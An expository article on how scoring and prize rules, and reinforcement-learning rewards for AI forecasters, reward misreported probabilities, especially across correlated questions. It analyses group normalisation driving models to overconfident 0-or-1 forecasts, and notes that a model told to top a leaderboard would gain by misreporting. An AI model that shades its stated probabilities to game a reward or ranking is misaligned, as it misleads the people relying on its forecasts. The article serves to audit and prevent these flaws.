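Realistic tournaments contain clusters of correlated questions. Suppose a tournament has 290 independent questions and ten copies of one more, all with full weight, and the forecaster has the same beliefs as before. If she reports 0.999 on all ten copies, she gains 692 points on them if the answer is yes, more than the 584 she expects from the rest of the tournament. If the answer is no, she loses over 6,000 and gets no prize. Even so, the expected square of her total, counting negative totals as zero, is about twice what it would be if she reported honestly. Four copies are enough to make 0.999 her best answer on them.

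Metaculus' remedy works well here. If each of the ten copies has a weight of one tenth, their combined score equals the score on a single question, and the tournament behaves as if it had 291 independent questions. The first estimate of the misreport drops back to 0.017. The forecaster gains nothing by giving different answers to the copies, because replacing those answers with their average would raise her combined log score whichever way the question resolved.

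Most clusters are not exact copies. For b questions with correlation ρ between them, a weight of

1/[1 + (b − 1)ρ]

brings the misreport on each one down to roughly that on an ordinary question. The weight is 1/b when ρ is 1, and 1 when the questions are independent. Errors in the two directions have different costs. Suppose an organiser assumes a correlation of 0.2 among ten questions and forecasters believe it is 0.8. The weight is then too high, and the first estimate of the misreport is about three times that on an ordinary question. If the organiser assumes 0.8 and forecasters believe 0.2, the misreport is only a third of the ordinary one. The cost in that case is information, because ten fairly separate questions count for little more than one and forecasters have less reason to research them. An organiser who cares mainly about honest answers should therefore err towards low weights.

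The correlation that matters is the one each forecaster believes in, which the organiser can't observe and which may differ between entrants. Weights also can't deal with an influence common to the whole tournament, such as a war or a recession, because dividing every weight by ten divides every total by ten and leaves the prize shares unchanged. The organiser would need other questions that the common influence doesn't affect.

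Weights can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs if the weights depend on how a question resolves. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this fault in the scoring used by Good Judgment Open, another forecasting website. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open, so each day counted for more if the question closed early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and the question otherwise resolves no after a year. A forecaster who believes this gets her best expected score by forecasting 74% for the first two weeks.

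Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the question's whole scheduled life and counting the days after an early resolution as zeros. Its FAQ suggests thinking of each day as a separate question with a weight decided in advance. Those daily questions all have the same answer, so averaging over time is a way of weighting b copies of one question by 1/b each.

### The exponential rule that came before

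From 2021 until the change in 2024, a forecaster's share was proportional to the exponential of her score, multiplied by the fraction of the time she had a forecast standing. Dempsey and Wainwright derived the exponential from betting in *Introducing Fortified Essays & Incentive-Compatible Kelly Strategy for Metaculus Tournaments*. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of her wealth that maximises its expected growth rate, or equivalently the expected logarithm of her wealth. If all entrants bet against one another this way, each entrant's final wealth is proportional to the exponential of her summed log scores.

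Because the logarithm of an exponential is linear, a forecaster who values the logarithm of her prize has a payoff linear in T, and honest answers are best for her however the questions are correlated. Dempsey and Wainwright attach two caveats. The first is that the denominator makes the shares add up to one, so an extra point raises the logarithm of her prize by an amount proportional to 1 − s, where s is her share of the pool. This amount hardly varies while s is small, but a forecaster who expects to win most of the pool in some outcomes and little in others becomes cautious.

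The second, more serious caveat is that the rule is nearly proper for the logarithm of the prize but not for the prize itself. On a single question, the exponential of the log score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who wants to maximise her expected prize therefore faces the improper rule from Metaculus' die example, and her best report is 0 or 1. Adding questions doesn't fix this, because the exponential of the summed log scores is the product of those probabilities. If the questions are independent and her share of the pool is small, she still does best to report 0 or 1 on each.

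Dempsey and Wainwright reply that anyone who does this will probably go bust, and that the eventual winner will almost surely be someone who maximises the logarithm. That is a fair prediction about who wins a long tournament, but it doesn't make the all-or-nothing strategy worse on average for the person who adopts it, and her forecasts are useless to the organiser whether or not she wins. The size of the pool limits the temptation to use this strategy, because with rivals' totals fixed, her share stops being convex once she holds half the pool.

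The squared rule's counterpart to the Kelly bettor is a forecaster who values the square root of her prize. The square root of T² is T as long as her total T stays positive, so she reports honestly under this rule. The table compares the rules, leaving aside the floor and rivals' totals.

| Share of pool proportional to | Honest, even with correlated questions, for someone who values | Someone who values money itself |
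|---|---|---|
| Total | The prize | Reports honestly |
| Square of total | The square root of the prize | Moves away from the field, less so as her expected total grows |
| Exponential of total | The logarithm of the prize | Goes to 0 or 1, however many questions there are |

An entrant who values the logarithm of her prize becomes cautious under the squared rule, because the logarithm of T² is concave. She moves her answers towards the other entrants' answers, and correlation between questions strengthens this effect too. An organiser who adopts either convex rule is therefore guessing entrants' attitude to risk. For small prizes, it is probably safer to assume that entrants value money linearly, which favours the squared rule over the exponential one.

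### When only the top places count

Many contests reward only the highest totals. An extra point then matters only if it moves a forecaster ahead of a rival, so its value depends on how close the scores are.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and another believes it has a 0.9 chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 0.8 by her own estimate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* also describes a fuller version of this game, which Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed in 2007. In their version, two forecasters receive a mixture of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. When rank matters,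 they typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

At least one winner has described doing something similar. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Many questions in such a contest are correlated for a forecaster who is unsure how good a team is, because an overrated team is overrated in every game it might play. His search could exploit these correlations without his having to specify them explicitly.

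To estimate how much such tactics help, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers, under the Metaculus scoring of the time. An honest entry finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. The best distortion of one question raised that to 16.2%, and the best distortion of two raised it to 17.3%. They found much less incentive to distort any one answer in contests with more than about ten questions, but this doesn't rule out gains from distorting several answers at once.

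When questions are correlated, a trailing forecaster can gamble with a much smaller increase in expected penalty. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) considers 100 questions that each have a true probability of 0.5 and are penalized by squared error. A perfect forecaster's total penalty is exactly 25. A contestant who answers 0.4 or 0.6 at random on each question has an average total penalty of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so she beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time.

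If the questions are correlated, she can improve her chance of winning by saying 0.6 on all of them. Her average penalty is still 26, but her errors now tend to go in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the standard deviation rises to 3.3 and her chance of winning to about 38%. If all the questions have the same answer, her chance is 50%. In each case she gives up one point of expected score. The language model that bases all its political answers on one presidential election result improves its chance of winning in the same way.

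### A leader who moves towards her rivals

Many people long believed that these problems fade as the number of questions grows. Aldous, for instance, remarks in passing that honesty is best in the long run. Monroe and colleagues disproved this for contests that give a single prize to the forecaster with the highest total quadratic score.

In the counterexample, each event has probability p or 1 − p, chosen by a fair coin flip. One forecaster knows which probability each event has. The others don't know, so their belief is 0.5 for every event. The events are independent, so correlation plays no part.

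The proof represents each forecaster's answers as a point in a space with one dimension per event, and the outcomes as a corner of a cube in that space. Under quadratic scoring, the forecaster whose point is closest to that corner wins. Monroe and colleagues show that the informed forecaster should report the point halfway between her beliefs and the centre of the cube, where her rivals are. She then wins whenever honest answers would have won, and in some other cases too.

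Suppose, for example, that the likely outcome of each event has probability 0.9 and the other forecasters all report 0.5. If the informed forecaster reports 0.9 for the likely outcomes, she beats the others when more than 70% of those outcomes occur. If she reports 0.7, she needs only more than 60%, but she gives up 0.04 points of expected score per question. Monroe and colleagues calculate that with 32 or more events, moving every answer by 0.2 in this way beats any set of answers within a root-mean-square distance of 0.04 of her beliefs. They prove that no equilibrium of the contest comes close to honest reporting, however many events there are.

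The theorem covers how far forecasters misreport, not how much they gain by it, and the gain can be tiny. With 32 events and rivals who all report exactly 0.5, the honest forecaster wins 99.92% of the time. Hedging to 0.7 raises that to more than 99.999%, so a real contestant might not bother. The gain is larger when the forecaster's advantage is smaller. If the likely outcome has a probability of only 0.6 and there are 100 events, an honest forecaster beats a single rival at 0.5 about 85% of the time, while one who reports 0.55 does so about 94% of the time.

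Correlation gives a leader a much stronger reason to copy her rival's forecasts. Suppose she is one point ahead under quadratic scoring with 40 questions to go. She believes the probability is 0.7 on each, and her only serious rival forecasts 0.5. If the questions are independent, honest forecasts give her about a 99% chance of winning, because they are likely to extend her lead. If all 40 depend on the same event, honest forecasts give her only a 70% chance, because she wins by 7.4 points if the event happens and loses by 8.6 if it doesn't. Copying her rival's 0.5 on every question guarantees a win, and she could forecast up to about 0.52 without risk. The organiser then doesn't get her better forecast on any of the 40 questions.

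Monroe and colleagues also found conditions under which two competitors stay nearly honest. Each must be uncertain enough about the other's answers and the outcomes, and must put their own chance of winning between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of winning is then nearly linear in a competitor's total score over the range that any one question can affect, which keeps their answers nearly honest. The largest misreport on any question shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of questions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many questions.

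These conditions are hard to meet. If one forecaster is even slightly better than the other, the race will not be close once the contest is long enough. The proof also relies on adding up many independent score differences, which makes the chance of winning change smoothly. If half the questions depend on one election, a single result can move the margin by many points, and the chance of winning jumps instead.

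With more than two strong competitors, each has to beat the best of the others. Monroe and colleagues expect this to push even skilled forecasters towards more extreme answers. They suggest showing less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that entrants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind. No contest with a single prize can remove the problem completely unless it picks the winner partly by lottery.

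### The Metaculus Cup of September 2026

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the seasonal contest before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

The squared rule applies to the Cup by default, because Metaculus uses its standard tournament scoring unless a competition's own page sets other terms. *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live* describes four-month contests with about four new questions a week, around 70 in total, and a $5,000 prize in two pools. That is a small tournament compared with the 300-question example. The forecaster who believes 0.6 against a field at 0.5 would report about 0.67 on each of 70 independent questions. The separate tournament for AI forecasters fits Metaculus'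 description of "essentially proper" better, because it has 300–500 questions a season, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*.

Registered bots, however, can't win money in a Metaculus competition unless its rules allow it. Without such an exception, an AI developer stands to gain a high rank and the resulting publicity from the Cup, so the analysis of top places applies better than the analysis of the squared prize.

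*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the summer Cup leaderboard from 20 August, when a bot was first with 661 points and a human second with 621. If the leader says 0.6 on a question throughout and the runner-up says 0.5, the lead grows by about 18 points if the answer is yes and shrinks by about 22 if it is no. Ten such questions that all depended on one event would add about 182 points to the lead or take away about 223, which is more than the 40 points separating the two. A leader who cared only about finishing first would do better to copy the runner-up's answers on all ten.

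## Checking the training reward of an AI forecaster

A developer who trains a language model to forecast also chooses a payoff function, sometimes without realizing it. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives the model a question that has already resolved, without its answer, and samples several responses. It scores each response, then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring ones more likely. The survey by Xu et al. (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describes several training runs that use a proper score, usually the negative Brier score, as the reward.

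Each outcome changes the model only slightly, but over thousands of questions the changes, on average, favour answers that raise the expected score. Honest probabilities remain the best answers, even to correlated questions, as long as the training code keeps the reward linear in the score. An auditor therefore has to trace the score from the line of code that calculates it to the line that updates the model, looking for any step that makes a point worth more in some outcomes than in others.

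### One event, several forecasts

*AlphaBet* is a good first case because all its forecasts of one event share one outcome, so the questions about that event are perfectly correlated. The training set has 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent forecasts each event on three to ten dates before it closes, for a total of 3,965 forecasts. On each date, it can search only for news published by then, using the replayable news environment from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026).

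The program scores each forecast separately, and the objective is the expected sum of the scores. *AlphaBet* proves that, whatever evidence the agent has gathered, the best report on each date is the probability supported by that evidence. The proof adds up the expected scores on each date, given what the agent knows then. It does not assume that outcomes on different dates are independent, but it does assume that nothing the agent reads reveals the answer.

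Adding the scores also avoids the fault in Good Judgment Open's averages, which gave each day's forecast more weight if a question closed early.

The shared outcomes did not stop the agent from learning. On later events, its Brier penalty was 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event and 0.731 for the untrained model. (This Brier penalty adds the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.)

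### Dividing rewards by their spread

The most common family of methods for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of G responses to the same question and turns their rewards into "advantages":

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (sd(R) + ε)

Here R_i is the reward for response i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

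Subtracting the group's mean score is harmless, because on average it multiplies the update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses in the group, and doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is group normalisation, distorts reports even when the payoff is linear. All the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the standard deviation of their scores depends on that outcome, so the division weights each question according to how it resolves.

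Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 and the group contains two responses, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows the results for the 0.9 response under quadratic scoring.

| Advantage of reporting 0.9 | If yes | If no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
| With normalisation | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |

Without normalisation, the overconfident response does worse on average, because its rare failures lose more points than its frequent successes gain. Normalisation makes the gains and losses the same size. In a group of two, the response with the better score is rewarded by the same amount however large the gap, and the overconfident response has the better score four times in five.

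For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived an approximate formula for yes-or-no questions, and *AlphaBet* extended it to any number of possible answers. In the limit of a large group, normalisation moves the reports towards a target in which the probability of outcome k is proportional to

q(k) / (σ_k + ε)

where q(k) is the honest probability and σ_k is the standard deviation of the score across sampled responses when k happens. This is a tilted probability, with the reciprocal of the spread as the value of a point. It equals the honest probability only if the spread is the same in every outcome.

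Suppose the sampled reports cluster closely around r. Under any smooth proper score, the spread of their scores is then proportional to 1 − r after a yes and to r after a no. If ε is negligible, the formula gives target odds equal to the honest odds multiplied by the odds of the current reports. With an honest probability of 0.8 and reports near 0.8, the target odds are 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Once the reports reach 0.94, the target is about 0.985. For any honest probability above 0.5, the target is higher than the current reports, so training keeps raising the reports toward 1.

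### What normalisation did in experiments

Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen. They first trained a minimal model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. The model could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99, and the reward was the log score. With group normalisation, it ended up reporting 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for all the others.

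Normalisation raised the expected calibration error from 0.002 to 0.239. This error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency after sorting forecasts into ten bins. The formula predicts almost exactly the higher figure. The true rates came from a uniform distribution, so categories with true rates above 50% average about 75%, and a report of 99% is 0.24 too high.

Bereket and Leskovec then trained a language model with four billion parameters to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect the activity of others. GRPO produced a calibration error of 0.292 with normalisation and 0.036 without. PPO and RLOO, two training methods that do not divide by the group's spread, did about as well as GRPO without normalisation in both experiments. All the models' forecasts fell on the right side of 50% about equally often, so a developer who tracked only this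 measure of accuracy would have missed the poor calibration.

The figure of 0.292 was measured late in normalised training, and may be worse than that of a model a careful developer would release. The run's validation reward began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec deliberately tested it at the same late stage as the other runs.

Models that forecast real events show the same pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on Polymarket questions, using the negative Brier score as the reward. With normalisation, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the normalised model's forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. Extreme forecasts can be right, since some questions have near-certain answers, but this model gave a probability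 of 1 even while its written reasoning included the caveat that it might be missing something.

Removing the division led some responses to switch between English and Chinese or break off mid-sentence. For a larger run on about 110,000 questions, Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and answers without an explanation. These penalties reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

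*AlphaBet* offers the closest comparison on real events, because its paired runs differed only in whether they used normalisation. With the log score as reward, the Brier penalty after 39 training steps was 0.779 with normalisation and 0.687 without. The normalised run left the model a worse forecaster than before training. With the Brier score as reward, the penalties were 0.763 and 0.673, but about half of that gap comes from 121 unusable answers in the normalised run, which received the worst possible score. In both pairs, most of the loss among usable forecasts was in calibration, and the models did not differ significantly in how often they picked the right outcome.

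Normalisation need not always cause overconfidence. If the likeliest outcomes happened to have the largest spreads, the same formula would flatten the forecast.

Developers use the division because it stabilises training and does little harm where answers are simply right or wrong. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, note that with such rewards GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √(pass rate) on each question, where the pass rate is the share of correct responses. This function always rises with the pass rate, so the division changes the emphasis on hard and easy problems but not the best answer to a mathematics problem. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Forecasting scores are noisy and finely graded, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division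 improved results with rewards of that kind but made little difference where rewards were sparse and noise-free.

### One reward for a bundle of questions

So far each reward has covered one forecast. Suppose a program asks several questions at once, adds up the scores and gives the whole response a single reward. Honest answers are still best unless the reward is normalised, in which case the best answer to one question can depend on the others.

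What follows is a derivation from *AlphaBet*'s published formula, not an experimental result. Treat each combination of answers, y, as one outcome with probability P(y). Let σ(y) be the standard deviation of the total score across sampled responses when y happens, and ignore ε. The target for question k is then

Σ P(y)/σ(y), over combinations in which k is yes, divided by Σ P(y)/σ(y), over all combinations

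Since σ(y) depends on the reports and outcomes of all the questions, the target for one question depends on the others.

In the earlier example of the northern and southern states, the party has a 0.8 chance in the north and a 0.5 chance in the south. Suppose the sampled reports centre on those honest values and vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each question. Under quadratic scoring, the spread of the total is about 2 × 0.05 × √D, where D is the sum of the squared errors on the two questions. The table gives the honest probability of each combination and its weight in the target, first with the correlation used earlier and then with independent states.

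| Party wins | Spread of total | Correlated: honest | Correlated: target | Independent: honest | Independent: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | 0.054 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| North only | 0.054 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| South only | 0.094 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.094 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The northern target is 0.88 in both cases, up from 0.8. The southern target is 0.50 if the states are independent and 0.54 if they are correlated. Normalisation gives more weight to the outcomes in which the north goes as expected, and when the states are correlated, the party tends to win the south in those outcomes too.

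These starting targets move as the reports move, because the spreads change. If the variation between responses keeps the same form, the independent pair settles at 0.89 for the north and 0.50 for the south. The correlated pair goes to 1 for both, so the model would end up certain of a southern result that has even odds given its evidence. With a somewhat weaker correlation, the pair would stop short of 1.

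This happens because the spread grows with √D, so dividing by it has the same effect as using −√D as the payoff instead of the total score. That payoff is convex in the total, so it rewards variance. With only one question, √D is the absolute error, and a report of 0 or 1 minimises its expected value.

Larger bundles of independent questions reduce the distortion, because D varies less from its average. With a hundred independent questions at 0.8, the reports settle at about 0.803. But suppose the answers all depend on a shared national mood, so that each question's probability of yes is 0.9 three times in four and 0.5 otherwise. Every question still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the reports settle at about 0.84, and adding more questions hardly changes this.

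All these figures depend on how responses differ. If responses that are optimistic about one state tend to be optimistic about the other, the spreads and the targets both change. An auditor would have to measure the spreads in a real run.

### Runs that score several answers together

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model with a bundled reward like this. The model gives several candidate answers in one response, with a confidence for each, for example tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If only one diagnosis can be right, the answers are correlated, because confirming one rules out the others.

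Averaging doesn't reward misreported confidence, because the number of answers is fixed. The bonus for correct answers doesn't either, because it depends on which answers the model gives and not on its confidence in them. (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) combines an accuracy bonus and a Brier score in a similar way for free-form forecasts.) Honest confidences are therefore best as long as the program does not divide by the group's spread. If it did, and all the responses named the same three diagnoses, exactly one of which was right, the bundle formula would give first targets of about 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28.

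*LoVeC* (2025) also elicits many probabilities per response, by training a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer. A mistaken assumption early in the answer can make several sentences wrong together.

Some versions of the *AlphaBet* agent make several forecasts in one episode and keep a notebook from one date to the next. The program still rewards and compares each date separately, so the bundle formula does not apply. One drawback is that a note gets no reward for improving later forecasts. The paper suggests that future versions could reward notes using the return from the whole episode. If a program then normalised those returns, the forecasts of one event would behave like copies of a single question, and the reports would again drift to 0 or 1.

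A different design deliberately lets the outcome of one question change the reward on another. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, the model answers questions and states its confidence in each answer. The program pools many answers and finds the confidence threshold above which the error rate stays within a chosen limit. It then rewards the model for stating confidence above the threshold on correct answers and below it on incorrect ones.

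The method is meant to rank answers by reliability, and it does this well. On mathematics problems, a user who tolerated 5% errors could accept 42.4% of the answers, compared with 0.8% after training with a Brier reward. But the stated confidences are not probabilities. If the threshold is fixed and an answer has probability p of being right, the expected threshold reward is 2p − 1 multiplied by a quantity that rises with the stated confidence. On its own, this reward is therefore highest at a confidence of 1 when p is above 0.5 and at 0 when p is below 0.5. Rodriguez and Rohrbach add rewards for using varied confidence scores, which work against this push towards 0 and 1.

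### Objectives that reward risk on purpose

Some training methods are designed to optimise something other than the expected total reward. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows in a small example that scoring a sequence of rewards by its sum, mean or maximum can favour different behaviour. Replacing the expected total can make it worthwhile for a forecaster to misreport its probabilities across correlated questions.

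Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, start from the objective

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]

where R is the total reward in an episode. A negative β makes training risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. They developed their method for control problems. If the episode were a list of forecasts, R would be the total score T and the objective would be the exponential payoff from the two-state example. A β of −2 would favour the risk-averse reports worked out there, and a β of 1 the risk-seeking ones.

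In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the same formula with a positive β, but take the expectation over the model's sampled responses to one prompt before averaging over prompts. They wanted the model to try more varied solutions to mathematics problems. With this change, if all the responses to a forecasting question agree, the formula reduces to their ordinary score, so an honest report beats any other single report. The objective adds a reward for disagreement between responses.

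Under quadratic scoring, a forecasting model gains by varying its reports slightly around an honest probability p once β exceeds 1/[2p(1 − p)], which is 2 when p is 0.5. In a toy problem, Jiang and colleagues needed a β of at least 4 to escape a poor solution. With β at 4, the model would gain by varying its reports on every question whose honest probability is between about 0.15 and 0.85.

Correlation between questions lowers the value of β above which a model gains by misreporting. Suppose one reward covers ten questions, each with a probability of 0.5, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Once β exceeds about 0.54, the model gains by raising all its reports in some responses and lowering them all in others.

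Best-of-k training rewards the highest score among k responses. For right-or-wrong answers, this is "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It suits problems where a checker can pick out the correct attempt, but nobody can pick out the best forecast before the event. Suppose ten questions depend on one evenly balanced election, and the reward is the best total among four responses. Honest responses all score 7.5. If each response instead picks a winner at random and answers every question 0 or 1 to match, the best one scores 10 unless all four picked the loser, so the reward averages 9.4. This gamble beats honest forecasting because the questions are correlated. If they were independent and each response guessed 0 or 1 on every one, the best of four would average only 6.6.

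Clipping a total has a similar effect. Suppose a program raises any total below 6 to 6, perhaps to keep a few very low totals from dominating an update. The model answers ten questions, each with a probability of 0.8, under quadratic scoring.

| Report on all ten questions | Expected reward, independent | Expected reward, all the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.40 | 8.88 |
| 1 | 8.04 | 9.20 |

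When the questions are independent, the floor on the total score almost never matters, and honest forecasts easily score better than claims of certainty. But when the questions all resolve together, the floor limits the penalty for being wrong, so the model does better by claiming certainty. An upper limit on the total would instead encourage caution.

Clipping the score on each question separately can make the score improper, though it does not create a hedge across questions. *AlphaBet* treats any probability below a floor of 0.001 as 0.001 in its log score, and shows that the result is no longer proper. A model can then raise its expected score by reporting 0 for a very unlikely outcome. On a yes-or-no question, this works for beliefs up to about 2.7 times the floor, or 0.27% for a floor of 0.001. The effect is negligible for most questions, but a floor of 1% would affect every belief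 below about 2.7%. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no floor.

Programmers also use "clipping" for a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a response. Bereket and Leskovec tested this kind, including a very tight limit, and found no systematic bias. A third kind shrinks the whole update if it is too large, as Turtel and colleagues did in 2025. In principle, this gives less weight to batches with many outcomes the model had rated unlikely, and correlated questions can produce many of these at once. Any harm in that study was probably small, since the model trained with GRPO without normalisation had a calibration error of 0.054.

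### Choosing which version to keep

During training, a developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and usually keeps the one with the best score on a set of validation questions. Even if every training update uses a linear reward, choosing a checkpoint this way is nonlinear in the scores because only the highest one counts.

Suppose 40 validation questions all depend on one evenly balanced election. A checkpoint that reports 0.5 on all of them scores 30 points. One that reports 0.9 on all of them scores 39.6 if they all resolve yes and 7.6 if they all resolve no, for an average of 23.6. If another checkpoint reports 0.1 on all of them, one of the two overconfident checkpoints will outscore the one that reports 0.5, whoever wins the election.

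*AlphaBet* chose checkpoints and settings using 344 forecasts on only 80 events, all of which closed in January or February 2026. It then tested the result on separate events from March to May, so a lucky choice could not inflate the reported scores. Selection is also a much weaker form of optimization than training, because it picks from a limited number of versions instead of updating the model thousands of times. Selection is a bigger concern when a developer tests many settings on the same validation questions.

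### A linear reward and a risk-neutral model

The training objective determines which responses a program reinforces, but it doesn't settle what the trained model will pursue in use, for at least three reasons.

Small hedges barely lower the expected score. In the two-state example, hedging from 0.5 to 0.465 on the south lowers it by only 0.0012 points, while the outcome of the question moves the score by about 0.035 points either way. The average loss would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 3,300 independent questions of this kind, more than three times the number of events in *AlphaBet*'s training set. A linear reward could therefore leave a habit of hedging in place if the model already had it.

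Training may also never give the model a chance to hedge. If it sees one question at a time, it has no other answers whose risk it could offset. A model that learns to answer single questions honestly may still hedge when it gets forty related questions in one prompt, and good calibration on single questions can't show whether it would.

Finally, the prompt can introduce a payoff separate from the training reward. *AlphaBet* tells its agent that it will be scored with a proper scoring rule and that both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging" will worsen its score. If a user instead told the same trained model to, say, finish first on a leaderboard, a capable model that followed the instruction would have a reason to misreport, even though its training reward was linear.

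It is also unsafe to infer from a model's overconfidence that it is taking risks with its total score. The overconfident model in Bereket and Leskovec's artificial experiment was a table of adjustable numbers, one for each pairing of a category with a possible report. The table represented neither a preference for risk nor a total score, and it became overconfident because normalisation reinforced the wrong answers.

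### A checklist for auditing a pipeline

1. **Write out the reward for one response.** Include every report and every outcome that can affect it. If another question's outcome does more than add a separate term, calculate the tilted probabilities for a few realistic examples.
2. **Find the line that calculates the advantages.** Check whether it divides by a standard deviation, and over which responses. Software defaults may add the division even if the written description of the method omits it. After removing it, read samples of the output for gibberish.
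3. **Check every other divisor and weight.** The program should fix the number of questions, dates or points by which it divides before anyone knows the outcomes.
4. **List every floor, ceiling and threshold.** Note whether each applies to a probability, a single score, a total or the size of an update. For limits on a total, calculate the expected reward when all the related questions go wrong together.
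5. **Look for a maximum.** It may be in the reward, in the choice of responses to train on or in the choice of checkpoint. Count how many separate events lie behind the validation questions, and keep a later set of events for the final test.
6. **Run the pipeline on invented questions with known probabilities.** A small model like the one in Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment is enough. Draw the outcomes from a correlated distribution, train once with single questions and once with bundles, and compare the final reports with the true probabilities.
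7. **Confirm that the test can detect a fault.** Repeat it with normalisation switched on, which should drive single-question reports to the extremes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes families of rewards with an adjustable bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence, which could serve the same purpose.
8. **Question the trained model under the conditions in which people will use it.** Ask the same question alone and among related ones, with the real prompt, and record any stated prize, rank or target that could act as a second payoff function.

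## Choosing a payment rule that keeps correlated answers honest

A developer can often make a training reward linear by deleting a line of code, but an organiser who pays people can't change how they value money. Let v(x) be the value a forecaster puts on a payment of x. If the organiser pays her x(T) for a total score of T, her payoff function is u(T) = v(x(T)), so paying a fixed sum per point leaves u as curved as v. The organiser can still choose what the payment depends on. Some choices remove the own-question distortion, some remove the cross-question hedge, and a few remove both.

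The forecaster of the two neighbouring states gives the party a 0.8 chance of winning the north and a 0.5 chance of winning the south (0.6 if it wins the north and 0.1 if it loses there). Her v(x) is −exp(−2x). When the organiser pays her one unit of money per point, she reports 0.678 for the north and 0.465 for the south.

### Paying for one question drawn at random

The organiser can score every question but pay for only one, drawn at random. With m questions and equal chances, her expected payoff is

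(1/m) × (E[v(S₁)] + E[v(S₂)] + … + E[v(S_m)])

where S_k is her score on question k. Each term contains only one of her reports, so no answer can insure another, however the questions are correlated. But each term is also what she would maximise if that question were the only one, so the own-question distortion stays. In the test case she reports 0.670 for the north and exactly 0.5 for the south.

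*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) relies on such a draw to stop people from hedging between a belief question and a second task. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) also uses one. Participants made three guesses about the same urn in each round, and the experimenters paid for at most one of the three.

As with question weights, the chances in the draw must not depend on how or when the questions resolve.

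A random draw also lowers the average payment, to a hundredth if the organiser pays the ordinary amount for one question out of a hundred. Multiplying the payment by the number of questions restores the average but makes the reward one large gamble. In the test case, doubling the payment moves the northern report from 0.670 to 0.615, and the effect is much worse with a hundred questions. In the earlier example of a hundred correlated questions, a mildly risk-averse forecaster who believed 0.8 on each reported 0.65 when paid for the total. If the organiser instead draws one question and pays a hundred times its score, she reports about 0.56. A random draw therefore suits small payments, and an organiser who scales up the payment to keep the budget the same can get worse answers than by paying for the total.

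### Forecasters who can hedge through the draw

The proof above assumes that the forecaster maximises expected utility, meaning that she weights the value of each result by its probability. Many people instead dislike ambiguity, so they prefer a bet with known odds to a similar bet with unknown odds. The draw itself can serve as a hedge for them.

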